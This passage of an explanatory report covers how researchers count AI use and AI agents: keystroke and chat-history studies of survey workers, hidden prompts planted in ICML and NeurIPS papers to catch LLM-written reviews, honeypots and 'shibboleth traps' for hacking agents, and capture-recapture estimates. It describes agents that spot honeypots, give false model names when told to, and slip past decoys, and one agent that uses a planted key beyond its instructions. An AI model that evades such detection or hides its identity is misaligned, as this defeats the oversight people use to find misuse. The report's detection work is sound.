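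A larger keystroke study found a similar rate on Prolific. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) examined 928 participants from three studies between May and July 2025. They flagged people who had pasted text or typed too little to have produced their answers, then checked each case by hand. About 9 percent had submitted answers they could not have typed, despite measures to discourage this. The team attributes these answers to AI or "other forms of outsourced responding", so the figure may include people who copied from a website or got help from a friend.

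### Reading the chat histories

Donated chat histories give the most direct evidence because they show what people asked a chatbot while taking part in a study. Sehgal and colleagues searched the ChatGPT histories of their 408 donors for messages sent between the start and end of a Prolific submission, and found at least one in 1.76 percent of submissions. They then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of the answer. The model flagged 7,100 submissions, or 1.00 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.72 to 1.32 percent.

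One of the researchers checked 100 of the overlapping submissions and agreed with the model on 88. The 1 percent figure could therefore be somewhat off, but the rate for the conversations in these histories could not exceed 1.76 percent even if every overlapping message had supplied an answer. The share of workers who had ever used ChatGPT on a study, 68 percent, is less certain, because the average worker had about 1,700 submissions and a single false positive would count that worker as a user.

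Most of the assistance was brief. In 40 percent of the affected submissions, the worker sent ChatGPT only one message. In the rest, the messages typically spanned 29 percent of the time spent on the study. The workers seem to have wanted help with particular answers, whereas an agent would complete the whole survey. More than half of the affected submissions involved an attitude, preference or other personal response, where a chatbot's answer is least useful to a researcher.

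These histories also show a large gap in the other methods. Only 57.5 percent of the affected submissions included help with a free-form answer. In many of the others, participants got help choosing an option, giving a rating or entering a number. In those cases there is no text for a classifier to examine, and a record of pasting won't show that someone asked ChatGPT which box to tick.

A platform that used payment records to count rejected submissions would also miss almost all of this use. Researchers approved 99.6 percent of the AI-assisted submissions that they either approved or rejected, nearly the same rate as for unassisted ones. They even approved all 60 submissions in which the chat showed that the study had prohibited AI.

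### How 1 percent and 34 percent can both be right

The published figures count different things, and this explains much of their spread.

| Source | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zulkey | Prolific users who said they had ever used AI on open-ended questions | 34% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | Summaries that a classifier marked as AI | 33–46% |
| Rilla and colleagues | Participants who copied or pasted on one page | 45% |
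| Xu and Malkin | Participants flagged in one survey | 8% on Prolific, 84% on Mechanical Turk |
| Asher and colleagues | Participants in three Prolific studies whose answers they could not have typed | 9% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Workers who had ever used ChatGPT on a study | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions to which ChatGPT contributed | 1% |

Rare use adds up over a long career. If someone gets help on a share r of their submissions, and each occasion is independent, the probability that they have done so at least once in m submissions is

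1 − (1 − r)^m

A worker who uses ChatGPT on one submission in 250 has a 70 percent chance of having used it at least once after 300 submissions. The 21 heaviest users among the 408 workers accounted for most of the assisted submissions, averaging about 217 each, while the other 258 who had ever used ChatGPT averaged about 10.

The rate also depends on the kind of task. Suppose that 3 percent of studies ask for a long piece of writing and 30 percent of submissions to them involve AI, while the rate in all other studies is 0.1 percent. The overall rate would be 1 percent, but a researcher running one of the writing studies would find 30 percent. Such differences could reconcile the donated histories with the 8 or 9 percent in the keystroke studies, which all included written answers. Nobody has yet tested this by applying both methods to the same submissions.

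The self-reports are harder to reconcile with the histories. In a follow-up to the 2026 survey, 63 percent of respondents said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68 percent of those had used it on a study, as the donors had, then at least 43 percent of the whole sample should have said so. Only 11 percent did when asked directly, and the list experiment raised the estimate to 14 percent. Some people had probably forgotten a few occasions among hundreds of submissions, or didn't think of them as help. Others may have lied even in the list experiment. In either case, the small gap between the two methods is not good evidence that people were telling the truth.

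### Who didn't donate

Sehgal and colleagues recruited only people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, so their 1 percent rate should be higher than the rate on Prolific as a whole. If less frequent users never used ChatGPT on studies, the overall rate would be about 0.6 percent. But 76.5 percent of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers didn't see those conversations. If the donors had used other services on as many additional submissions as they used ChatGPT, their rate would be 2 percent.

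People with something to hide may also have refused to take part. Of 2,884 eligible workers in the original study, 767 completed it and donated their chats. The researchers later asked these 767 for their Prolific records, and 425 agreed. Those who agreed used ChatGPT about as often as those who didn't, which is some evidence against bias at this second step, though the two groups could still have differed in how often they used it on studies. The comparison doesn't cover the first step, where nearly three-quarters of the eligible workers dropped out.

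The 21 heaviest users contributed 0.64 of the 1.00 percentage points, so missing other people like them could change the estimate a lot. If such people were three times as common among all weekly users as among the donors, the rate would rise to about 2.2 percent. They might well be more common, since someone who regularly breaks the rules has a good reason not to donate their chats. However, the donors gave their chats months before anyone asked for their Prolific records, so they had little reason to delete incriminating conversations first.

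The invitations went out through Prolific, so anyone the platform had already expelled for using AI could not have been in the sample. A person running agents on several accounts would be unlikely to volunteer, and the agents might not use a ChatGPT account. The study also covered only one platform and three countries, so its low rate can't be applied to Mechanical Turk.

The denominator may also make the rate look slightly lower, because it includes submissions that workers abandoned or that ended when a screening question excluded them. Workers had less opportunity to use a chatbot in these submissions, many of which never reached a researcher's final data. The share of AI-assisted responses among completed questionnaires could therefore be somewhat above 1 percent, even for the same 408 people.

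## What can hidden instructions and decoy systems count?

Detectors that look for pasting or fast typing will always flag some humans. Hidden instructions and decoy systems avoid this by planting something that an honest person would almost never trigger.

A hidden instruction is text that people don't see but a language model reads. A model that follows it leaves a recognisable trace in its output, such as a phrase nobody is likely to write by chance. Two of the five tests in Zhang and colleagues' audit of survey platforms used such instructions. A decoy system, or honeypot, is a computer, file or password with no legitimate use, so anyone who uses it is suspect. Security teams have used honeypots since at least the 1980s, according to *SoK*, a review of honeypots and language models by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025).

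If false positives are negligible, the total is a lower bound, and the hard part is finding out how many cases the trap misses.

### Two random phrases per paper

In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. Each reviewer worked under one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

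For each paper, the conference's organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, drew two phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000 (*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, 2026). They then hid text in the PDF that told any language model to use both phrases in its review. The chance of drawing any given pair was under one in ten billion.

The chance of wrongly flagging a reviewer is higher than that, because a human review may well contain a few of the dictionary's phrases. If each human review contains seven, the probability that one randomly drawn phrase is among them is 7/170,000, or about 1 in 24,000. A test with a single phrase would therefore produce about two false flags across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban. With two drawn phrases, the probability that both are among the seven is about (7/170,000)², or 1 in 590 million. The chance of even one false flag in 53,000 reviews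 is then about 1 in 11,000, close to ICML's own figure of 1 in 10,000. The organisers also checked every flagged review by hand, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it.

The method builds on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which explains why the phrases have to be random. If organisers chose a phrase because it was rare in past reviews, the test would repeatedly flag anyone who used it out of habit. When the phrase is drawn at random, the limit on false positives holds however people write.

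*Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews Generated by Large Language Models*, by the same team, reports no false flags in a test on 38,050 human-written reviews. That result alone would still allow an error rate as high as 1 in 12,700, or about four false flags at ICML. The random draw gives a much stronger guarantee than a test on any realistic number of known humans.

### 795 reviews out of how many?

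The instructions exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. ICML removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers, who had been required to review in order to submit their own work.

The 795 reviews were 1.5 percent of the roughly 53,000 written under the ban, a total given in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The organisers' figure of about 1 percent is lower because it also counts reviews written under the permissive policy, which had no such ban. About 63 percent of reviewers, or some 11,000 people, were under the ban, and the test caught about 4.5 percent of them.

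Models sometimes fail to follow hidden instructions, though most followed them over 80 percent of the time in the organisers' experiments shortly before the submission deadline. If these failures were the only source of misses, the 795 detected reviews would imply a true total of at most about 1,000 (795 / 0.8 = 994), or 1.9 percent of the reviews under the ban.

Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers anonymously in July 2026. Of the 732 who said they were banned from using a language model, 165 (22.5 percent) admitted using one. The survey excluded reviewers whom ICML had caught, so the hidden instructions had missed all 165. If the respondents were typical, about 2,400 uncaught reviewers broke the ban, and the hidden instructions caught roughly one violator in six. Only about 7 percent of reviewers answered, and those who had broken the ban may have been less willing to answer or to confess,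 so the proportion caught could well be lower.

The test missed so many because it detects only reviewers who give the paper to a model and copy the output into the review. Someone who only asks a chatbot to tidy their own paragraph or explain a theorem leaves no trace. Of all reviewers who reported using a model, 74 percent had used it to polish their writing and 67 percent to understand the paper. Under the permissive policy, 91.5 percent of reviewers reported some use, but the test flagged only 2.9 percent of their reviews.

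Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the test may catch only "some of the most egregious and careless uses". The hidden text was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period, so careful reviewers had been warned about it.

Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial classifier of AI text. Among reviews of papers under the ban, it rated 52 percent as human-written and 48 percent as AI-generated or mixed. The 48 percent is hard to interpret because the ban allowed inadvertent use of language models in tools such as grammar checkers, and text classifiers often label polished human reviews as AI-generated.

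A randomised comparison within the study is more informative. The study randomly assigned one of the two policies to reviewers who had said they would accept either. The classifier rated 48 percent of their reviews as human-written under the ban and 35 percent under the permissive policy. Its errors should affect both groups similarly, so the 13-point gap is good evidence that the ban reduced AI use, though it doesn't show how much use remained.

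| What one counts at ICML | Share |
|---|---|
| Flagged reviews, out of all reviews | 0.9% |
| Flagged reviews, out of those under the ban | 1.5% |
| The same, corrected for models that disobey | 1.9% |
| Flagged reviewers, out of those under the ban | about 4.5% |
| Uncaught reviewers under the ban who admitted using a model | 22.5% |
| Reviews of papers under the ban that the classifier did not rate as human-written | 48% |

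All of these figures concern the use of language models, not autonomous agents. The accounts belong to researchers whom the conference recruited, and most of them probably did some of the work themselves. A few may have handed the whole job to an agent, but the two phrases would look the same in the review either way. A hidden instruction in a survey may also fail to distinguish an agent from a person using a chatbot, because a person who copies the whole page into the chatbot may copy the instruction too.

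### Objections from reviewers

NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, also hid instructions in its papers in 2026. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots, to keep the papers confidential, but lets them use chatbots for background research. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the instructions were to use phrases such as "The claims of the paper".

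Many people would write that phrase unprompted. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, told the magazine that she had found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed, and in her own. If the prompt used the same phrases in every paper, the guarantee that comes from a random draw would not apply. NeurIPS may guard against false accusations in another way, such as acting only when several phrases appear together. The organisers said they couldn't discuss the details without making the method less effective, so outsiders can't work out its false positive rate.

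Other objections are about trust. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, wrote that a trap which presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". He had rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden text to manipulate AI reviewers, and changed his mind only after finding similar text in a second paper. He suspects that other reviewers have penalised papers for the same reason. The organisers say they are telling reviewers who notice the text not to penalise papers for it.

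Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML and helped develop the method, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support". He is not a neutral source, but several people in Kim and colleagues' survey praised it too. They also called it "already obsolete", because reviewers and newer models can get around it. If they are right, the count could fall from year to year even while AI use grows, as with attention checks.

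### Eight possible agents in eight million attempts

Researchers can use decoys to look for agents where there is no list of participants. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, set up servers that looked easy to break into to see who would try. Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe about three months of results, up to January 2025, in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. The decoys used ten network addresses in various countries, had domain names that sounded sensitive, and appeared in search engines popular with hackers.

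The decoy servers' welcome messages, command outputs and files contained hidden instructions, such as to enter a particular meaningless command. Scripted bots can't follow unexpected instructions, so a visitor that obeyed was either a language model or a curious human. To tell these two apart, Reworr and Volkov measured response times. Their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while a person needs several seconds to read and type. Response time alone could not have identified the agents, because most scripted bots were just as fast.

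The servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents. At least one of the eight was probably human, since it obeyed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a post about the same project, reports that slightly earlier, at 7.6 million attempts, seven visitors had passed only the obedience test and one had passed both tests.

The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, later showed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones, though it gives no date for these totals. The rate is still about one potential agent per million interactions. A single script can produce thousands of interactions, so the total is a poor guide to the number of attackers, and the rate can't be read as the share of attackers that are agents.

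The steady rate is also weak evidence that AI hacking hasn't grown. With so few cases, the true rate could have doubled without anyone noticing. The test may have become less sensitive too. If the share of agents that obey hidden instructions fell from 80 to 20 percent while the number of agents quadrupled, the count would stay the same. An agent that reasons at length before each command could also be too slow to pass the speed test, so it would never count as confirmed.

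### Agents that stay away, and agents that resist

*Hunting for AI Hackers* concluded from the low share that hacking agents were "in the very early stages of technology adoption for mass hacking". That was a fair reading for early 2025, provided it is limited to mass hacking. Decoys record only the attackers that visit them, and an agent sent against one chosen company would have no reason to visit Palisade's servers. A public server mostly attracts unsophisticated attacks aimed at every address the attacker can find, and Bridges and colleagues found that honeypot studies in general mostly record this kind of traffic.

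Agents can also ignore decoys. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, built a mock database with decoys beside a real weakness, a page that leaked a working access key. In both sessions that had decoys, a small language model found the key and took the protected records in six requests without touching a decoy. Two sessions with one model can't establish a rate, but they show that an agent with a working route to its goal may never explore further.

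Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a fake one, which an agent used in 19 of 20 sessions. The task description had told the agent where to look, so the 95 percent rate doesn't measure how often an agent would find the bait by itself. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that a decoy's sensitivity can range from near zero to near 100 percent, depending largely on where it is placed. Researchers could use planted agents to estimate how many of the agents that reach a decoy go undetected, but not how many agents never reach it.

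Some attackers may also recognise decoys. Bridges and colleagues cite a study that identified over 19,000 honeypots on the internet from their default responses. In an experiment described in *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), an agent correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases when told which clues to look for, and 19 percent when not.

Pasquini and colleagues found hidden instructions unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5, and they warn that the injected text immediately alerts the agent that the environment is hostile. A count of agents that follow such instructions will therefore tend to overrepresent older and weaker models. The count could rise because more agents are active, or only because more attackers have switched to a cheap model that follows the instructions.

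Legitimate agents can also touch decoys, so a touch doesn't prove bad intent. In one of Ghifiardi's later trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but chose a fake one it came across, and lost its access. This is a false positive for a security team but a correct detection for a researcher who wants to count agents of every kind. The trials were small, and in another one a legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. Still, legitimate agents will probably touch decoys more often as more people give agents routine work, so a rise in touches won't necessarily mean more attacks.

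### Making agents write for what they want

Pasquini and colleagues, including Reworr, who had worked on the Palisade decoys, published a different approach in November 2026. Their decoys make an agent behave in a revealing way to get something it is seeking; they no longer rely on hidden commands. The team calls them shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which people gave themselves away by how they pronounced that word.

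One trap is a fake server that offers passwords and keys. To get them, a visitor must state which language model it is running on and write several short documents, such as a risk assessment for the planned change. Real companies often require similar paperwork, so the request looks normal. An agent can refuse to obey an injected command and still reach its goal, but it can't get the keys from this server without writing the documents.

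The researchers tested the traps on 15 models, which ran in several popular agent programs and carried out seven kinds of attack. In 32 percent of the runs, the agent gave at least one false model name, often that of a retired model. The researchers therefore ignored a list of names that agents often gave falsely and accepted the first plausible name that remained, which was correct in 89 percent of runs. When an agent gave no usable name, they compared its writing with samples from known models. On the two traps that collected writing, the combined method identified the right model 90 to 92 percent of the time.

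Most of that accuracy comes from agents giving their true names. The writing alone identified the model in only 36 to 54 percent of runs, compared with about 7 percent for random guessing. In a separate test, the researchers told six models to give a false name, which they did in 92 percent of runs. Accuracy based on the stated name fell from 95 to 8 percent. The combined method's accuracy fell just as far, because it accepts any plausible name.

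Identification by writing style fell much less, from 81 to 77 percent. Those figures are higher than in the main experiment partly because the classifier had already seen every model, agent program and task involved. An attacker using an unfamiliar model would be harder to identify. Still, this is good evidence that an agent can hide its name more easily than its style.

The 90 percent figure measures how well the traps distinguish between models, not how well they distinguish agents from people. All the visitors in the experiments were agents, and the writing classifier always picks the closest known model, so it would assign a model even to text written by a human. A security team could use these traps to estimate which models are most common among the agents that enter them. To estimate what share of all visitors are agents, the team would first have to test the traps on humans and scripted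 bots.

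## Can the overlap between detectors reveal the agents that all of them missed?

The overlap between two detectors' lists can be used to estimate how many agents both missed, if the detectors check the same accounts and never flag a human. Suppose one flags 60 accounts, the other flags 50, and 30 accounts are on both lists. The first detector caught 30 of the 50 agents on the second list, or 60 percent. If it caught the same share of all agents, its 60 flags are 60 percent of the total, so there are about 100 agents. The two lists together contain 80 different accounts, which leaves about 20 agents that both detectors missed.

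Write n₁ and n₂ for the lengths of the two lists and m for the number of accounts on both. Then m/n₂ estimates the first detector's sensitivity, and

N = n₁ / (m / n₂) = n₁ × n₂ / m

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, the simplest form of capture-recapture. Ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many in a second catch have marks. According to *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, estimates of this kind date to at least 1787. The method is attractive for counting agents because each list can be used to test the other, so nobody needs a validation sample of known agents.

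When the overlap is small, the estimate is unstable and tends to be too high, and with no overlap it is infinite. Cheng, Eck and Crawford (2019), in *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set*, recommend a correction by the statistician Chapman as less biased:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the example, Chapman's formula gives 99 instead of 100. If the lists had only 6 and 5 accounts, with one in common, it would give 20 instead of 30. Chapman also proved that no formula is unbiased for every population and list size.

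The usual variance for Chapman's estimate is

variance = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

For lists of 60 and 50 with 30 in common, the standard error is 7.8 and the 95 percent interval runs from 84 to 115. That interval allows for chance but not for mistakes in the assumptions.

### What the formula assumes

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives four conditions. The population must be closed, meaning that nobody joins or leaves between the two lists. Researchers must be able to match entries that refer to the same individual. The lists must be independent, so that being on one doesn't change the chance of being on the other. And every member must have the same chance of being observed. A fifth condition is that everything on the lists belongs to the population, which ecologists can usually take for granted because they can see whether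 a trapped animal is a hare.

The table shows how the first example changes when one of the first three conditions fails. In each case there are 100 agents at any one time, and one detector still flags 60 and the other 50.

| Problem | Accounts on both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 |
| Half the agents are replaced by new ones between the two lists | 15 | 200 |
| Researchers fail to match a third of the shared accounts | 20 | 150 |
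| The detectors rely on some of the same signals | 40 | 75 |
| Each detector specialises in a different kind of agent | 20 | 150 |

*Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, warns that the estimate will be too high if people enter or leave the population between counts, or if the same person isn't matched across lists. Online platforms can cause an extreme case of the first problem. If a platform suspends every account that one detector flags before the other detector runs, the two lists will have no accounts in common, however few agents there are. Both detectors therefore have to check the same accounts before anyone acts on the results.

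Matching the agents that two detectors found is easy when both detectors run on one platform and record account names, but much harder across platforms or when an operator abandons one account and opens another.

### Capable agents and innocent humans

The least realistic condition is that all agents are equally easy to catch. Suppose there are 200 agents, of which 100 are crude and 100 are capable. Each of two detectors catches 90 percent of the crude agents and 10 percent of the capable ones, and the detectors are independent within each group. Each list has 100 agents, 90 crude and 10 capable. The lists share 81 crude agents and 1 capable one, so the estimate is 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122 agents instead of 200.

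The two lists contain 118 different accounts, so a researcher would conclude that the detectors had missed 4 agents, when they had missed 82. The 95 percent interval for the total, about 117 to 127, is narrow but excludes the true total of 200. The overlap is large because both detectors catch the same half of the agents, the ones that are easy to detect, not because they catch nearly all of them.

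In general, if p₁ and p₂ are an agent's chances of being caught by each detector,

estimate ≈ N × (average p₁ × average p₂) / average of (p₁ × p₂)

The averages here are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.41, which again give an estimate of 122. By the same formula, the estimate would be correct if just one of the two detectors caught all agents equally well. For example, if the second detector caught half of each kind of agent, the lists would still have 100 accounts each but would share only 50, and the estimate would be exactly 200. The difficulty is finding a method that works equally well on crude and capable agents.

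If the same platform also has 10,000 humans, and each detector independently flags 1 percent of them by mistake, each list gains 100 humans, but the lists share only one of these. The estimate becomes 200 × 200 / 83, or about 480, with an interval from 420 to 540. It rises because wrongly flagged humans rarely appear on both lists, and accounts that appear on only one list increase the formula's estimate of how many are hidden.

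This error has the opposite sign to the one from capable agents, so the two can cancel. With a false positive rate of 0.28 percent, they would, and the estimate would be 200, the true number. The result also depends on whether both detectors flag the same humans. If all the false positives came from 200 careless people, each with a 50 percent chance of being flagged by each detector, the lists would share 132 accounts and the estimate would be about 300. A researcher who sees only the two list lengths and the overlap can't tell which of these situations produced them.

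Someone who knows the false positive rates can subtract the expected number of humans from the lists and the overlap. In the example with independent errors, this brings the estimate back to 122. The subtraction removes the error caused by wrongly flagged humans but not the error caused by capable agents.

### Adding a third list

With three detectors, researchers can measure some of the dependence between them. The detectors sort accounts into eight groups, according to which of them flagged each account, and only the group that all three missed is unobserved. The count x₁₁₀ is the number of accounts that detectors 1 and 2 flagged and detector 3 didn't, and the other counts are labeled the same way. A log-linear model expresses the logarithm of each expected count as a sum of terms: a baseline, three terms for how much each detector catches, three for how strongly each pair of detectors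 overlaps, and one for an interaction among all three.

That makes eight terms but only seven visible counts, so researchers usually set the last one, the highest interaction, to zero. This means that detectors 1 and 2 depend on each other just as strongly among the accounts that detector 3 flags as among those it doesn't. The number of accounts that all three missed is then

x₀₀₀ = (x₁₀₀ × x₀₁₀ × x₀₀₁ × x₁₁₁) / (x₁₁₀ × x₁₀₁ × x₀₁₁)

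The table applies this to the 200 agents, with a third detector as good as the other two and no false positives. The rows differ only in how well each detector catches the capable half. The last column gives Chao's lower bound, a cautious alternative.

| Capable agents each detector catches | Agents on at least one of three lists | Estimate from two lists | Log-linear estimate from three lists | Chao's lower bound |
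|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 114 | 111 | 134 | 118 |
| 10% | 127 | 122 | 200 | 136 |
| 20% | 149 | 142 | 280 | 165 |

At 10 percent, the log-linear estimate is exactly right, but only because the two groups are equally large and their detection rates, 90 and 10 percent, add up to 100 percent. If the detectors are slightly worse at catching capable agents, the estimate falls to 134, and if they are slightly better, it rises to 280. In each row the model reproduces all seven visible counts perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the estimate is right.

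False positives distort the estimate even more here than with two lists. If each detector wrongly flags 1 percent of 10,000 humans, the log-linear estimate for the 10 percent row would be about 90,000 agents. A researcher would notice this error because the platform has only 10,200 accounts.

### Why nobody can test the last assumption

With two lists, the highest interaction is the dependence between them, which statisticians measure with an odds ratio:

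odds ratio = (on both lists × on neither) / (only on the first × only on the second)

Two lists are independent if their odds ratio is 1. But calculating the odds ratio requires the number of agents on neither list, which is what the researcher wants to know. In the first example, 30 accounts are on both lists, 30 only on the first and 20 only on the second. The odds ratio is 1 if 20 agents are missing from both lists, and 3 if 60 are. The visible counts are the same in both cases, so the researcher can't tell from them which is true. With more lists, the same problem applies to a more complicated interaction, which always involves the agents on none of them.

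Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) argue in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that larger samples don't help either. They show how much the estimate depends on the assumption using four lists of civilian casualties in the 1999 Kosovo war, which contain 4,400 people between them. Setting the highest-order interaction among the lists to zero gives an estimate of 16,941, with a 95 percent interval from 5,304 to 28,579. Assuming that two of the lists are independent of each other gives 9,691, with an interval from 8,074 to 11,308.

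Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prefer the second assumption because they can defend it with facts about how the lists were made. The American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch had interviewed refugees in similar areas, and neither had made an overt effort to include or exclude the other's witnesses. With four lists, by contrast, assuming that the highest-order interaction is zero means making a claim about ratios of odds ratios, and hardly anyone could say whether that claim is plausible. They conclude that researchers who can't justify an assumption from the context of their data should not produce an estimate.

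Latent class models can also describe such a population, with crude and capable agents as the two hidden groups. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that a model with two groups needs at least four lists. Even with enough lists, the model's assumptions about the missing individuals are hard to state in plain terms.

Many researchers simplify the log-linear model by dropping some of the pairwise terms, using a statistical score to choose which ones. This gives narrower intervals, but the score is based only on the visible counts. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) examined three lists of people who inject drugs in Brussels, from a field study, two treatment centres and a crisis shelter. The lists included 306 different people. Depending on which pairwise terms the model included, the estimated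 total ranged from 370 to 880. In simulations based on these data, the 95 percent intervals from the best-scoring model contained the true number at most about 80 percent of the time.

In Brussels, the estimate using only the field study and the shelter was 272, fewer than the 306 people the researchers had already found. Such an impossible result suggests strong positive dependence between two lists, but researchers would see it only if the dependence were severe and they had a third list.

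### Lower bounds and ranges

A researcher who doesn't trust any single estimate can settle for a minimum. The statistician Anne Chao derived one that allows some individuals to be harder to catch than others. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, write it in terms of T lists, the number of individuals on exactly one list (Q₁) and the number on exactly two (Q₂):

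number missed ≥ ((T − 1) / T) × Q₁² / (2 × Q₂)

The derivation of this bound assumes that each agent has its own chance p of being on any given list. The expected number of agents on no list is then the sum of (1 − p)ᵀ over all agents. The expected value of Q₁ is T times the sum of p(1 − p)ᵀ⁻¹, and the expected value of Q₂ is T(T − 1)/2 times the sum of p²(1 − p)ᵀ⁻². The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality implies that the first sum multiplied by the third is at least the square of the second. Rearranging gives the bound, which is exact when p is the same for all agents.

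In the table's middle row, 27 agents are on one list and 27 are on two, so the detectors missed at least 9, and the total is at least 136. This lower bound is correct but not very informative, since the real total is 200. *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) warns that the bound severely underestimates the total when individuals differ widely, as we should expect AI agents to.

Even the minimum is guaranteed only under conditions that agent detectors may not meet. Most false positives appear on only one list, and the formula squares the number of accounts that do. With the 10,000 humans and 1 percent error rates, the formula would give a lower bound of about 1,570 agents when there are only 200.

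The bound also assumes that an agent is equally easy for every detector to catch. Suppose there are 300 agents, split equally among three kinds, and each of three detectors catches 80 percent of a different kind and 5 percent of the other two. Few agents would be on two lists, and the lower bound would be about 960. Running one detector on several occasions would fit Chao's assumption better, but an agent that can evade the detector once can probably evade it every time.

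*Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* addressed some of these problems in counting whooping cough cases by combining validation of its sources with capture-recapture. The study first merged all its administrative records into one list, on the assumption that they depended on one another. It then used Chao's bound because mild cases in older people are less likely to be tested and reported. Capable agents, like mild cases, are more likely to be missed, and two detectors that both analyse typing could be merged as the administrative records were.

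Another option is to state how strong the dependence might be and report the resulting range of totals. For two lists, Sun and colleagues multiply the usual estimate of the number missed by the lowest and highest plausible odds ratios. In the example with 80 accounts seen and 20 estimated to be missing, odds ratios from 1 to 3 give a total of 100 to 140. Raising the upper limit to 10 raises the highest total to 280. For the Brussels data, the 95 percent interval was 429 to 561 with odds ratios from 1 to 3, and 436 to 1,310 with 1 to 10.

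This makes the assumption visible, but researchers still have to choose the limits. Among the 200 crude and capable agents, the odds ratio between the two lists is about 21. A researcher who considered 10 a generous limit would report at most 158 agents.

Some agents may also be impossible for any of the detectors to catch. If 1,000 of them joined the platform, none of the lists would change, and neither would any estimate in this section. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier, 2016) therefore proposes estimating only the number of individuals whose chance of capture is above some threshold. For agents, that would mean estimating how many the current detectors have a reasonable chance of catching. This number would leave out the agents that are hardest to detect, but it would not depend on guesses about agents that leave no evidence.

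### A test on the actions of known agents

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, November 2026) tested capture-recapture on the actions of AI agents, rather than on accounts, in a setting where the true number of actions was known. When an agent changes a database or sends a message, several logs should record the action, but logs lose entries. Theodoro used the overlap between incomplete logs to estimate how many actions were missing from all of them.

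Theodoro's test system replayed recorded sessions of AI agents doing office tasks, with 316 to 353 actions per run in the main experiment. Two logs recorded the agents' requests as they happened. A third source was the end state, meaning the final contents of the system and any messages sent. During each run, he shut down the software that delivered the two logs and restarted it 15 to 45 seconds later. On average, 6.8 percent of the actions were then missing from all three sources. A separate ledger, not used by the estimator, recorded every action.

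His method merges the two request logs into one list because they fail together in an outage, so he doesn't treat them as independent. It then compares that list with the end state using the Lincoln-Petersen formula. The end state misses about two-fifths of actions for a different reason: later actions overwrite or undo them.

The 95 percent interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs, or 97 percent. The typical error was about 4 actions, compared with 22 for counting every action that appeared in at least one source. When Theodoro left out the end state and used only the overlap between the two request logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs, and the estimate was 54 actions too low on average. He had deliberately shut down both logs at the same time, so logs that fail independently might do much better.

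Theodoro planned 300 runs but excluded 23 under rules he fixed in advance, mostly because of timing problems. If all 23 count as failures, the success rate falls to 269 of 300, or 90 percent, and the study no longer meets its own standard, which required the lower confidence limit for that rate to be at least 90 percent. Counting all 23 as failures is probably too harsh. Most of them happened around times when the laptop went to sleep or was running on battery, and the interval contained the true value in 19 of the 20 that left complete records.

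The result comes from one test system on one laptop, and the runs weren't fully independent because they reused many of the same sessions. Theodoro also chose the mix of tasks, which determined how much the end state missed. But the difference between 269 and 10 is far too large for these weaknesses to explain.

### Failures without a warning

In four earlier experiments, Theodoro simulated the loss of log entries and found several ways the estimate could be ruined without any sign in the output. He required 95 percent intervals to contain the true value at least 90 percent of the time.

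| Problem | Intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|
| Matching entries by what the action did, instead of by an exact identifier | 89% for office tasks, 40% for infrastructure tasks |
| A tool that ran many actions at once, which no log itemised | 76% |
| Logs lost entries in blocks of 12 actions | 56% |
| Logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end state couldn't show | 19% |

The last row corresponds to capable agents that evade every detector. A modest link between what the logs lost and what the end state missed made most intervals wrong but barely wider than before. This link was almost absent in the main experiment, where the end state showed 59.6 percent of the actions that both request logs had lost and 60.4 percent of the rest. Theodoro could check this only because he had the complete ledger.

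He also tested the equivalent of false positives. When 5 percent of the entries in all three logs were forgeries, none of the intervals contained the true value.

### From actions to accounts

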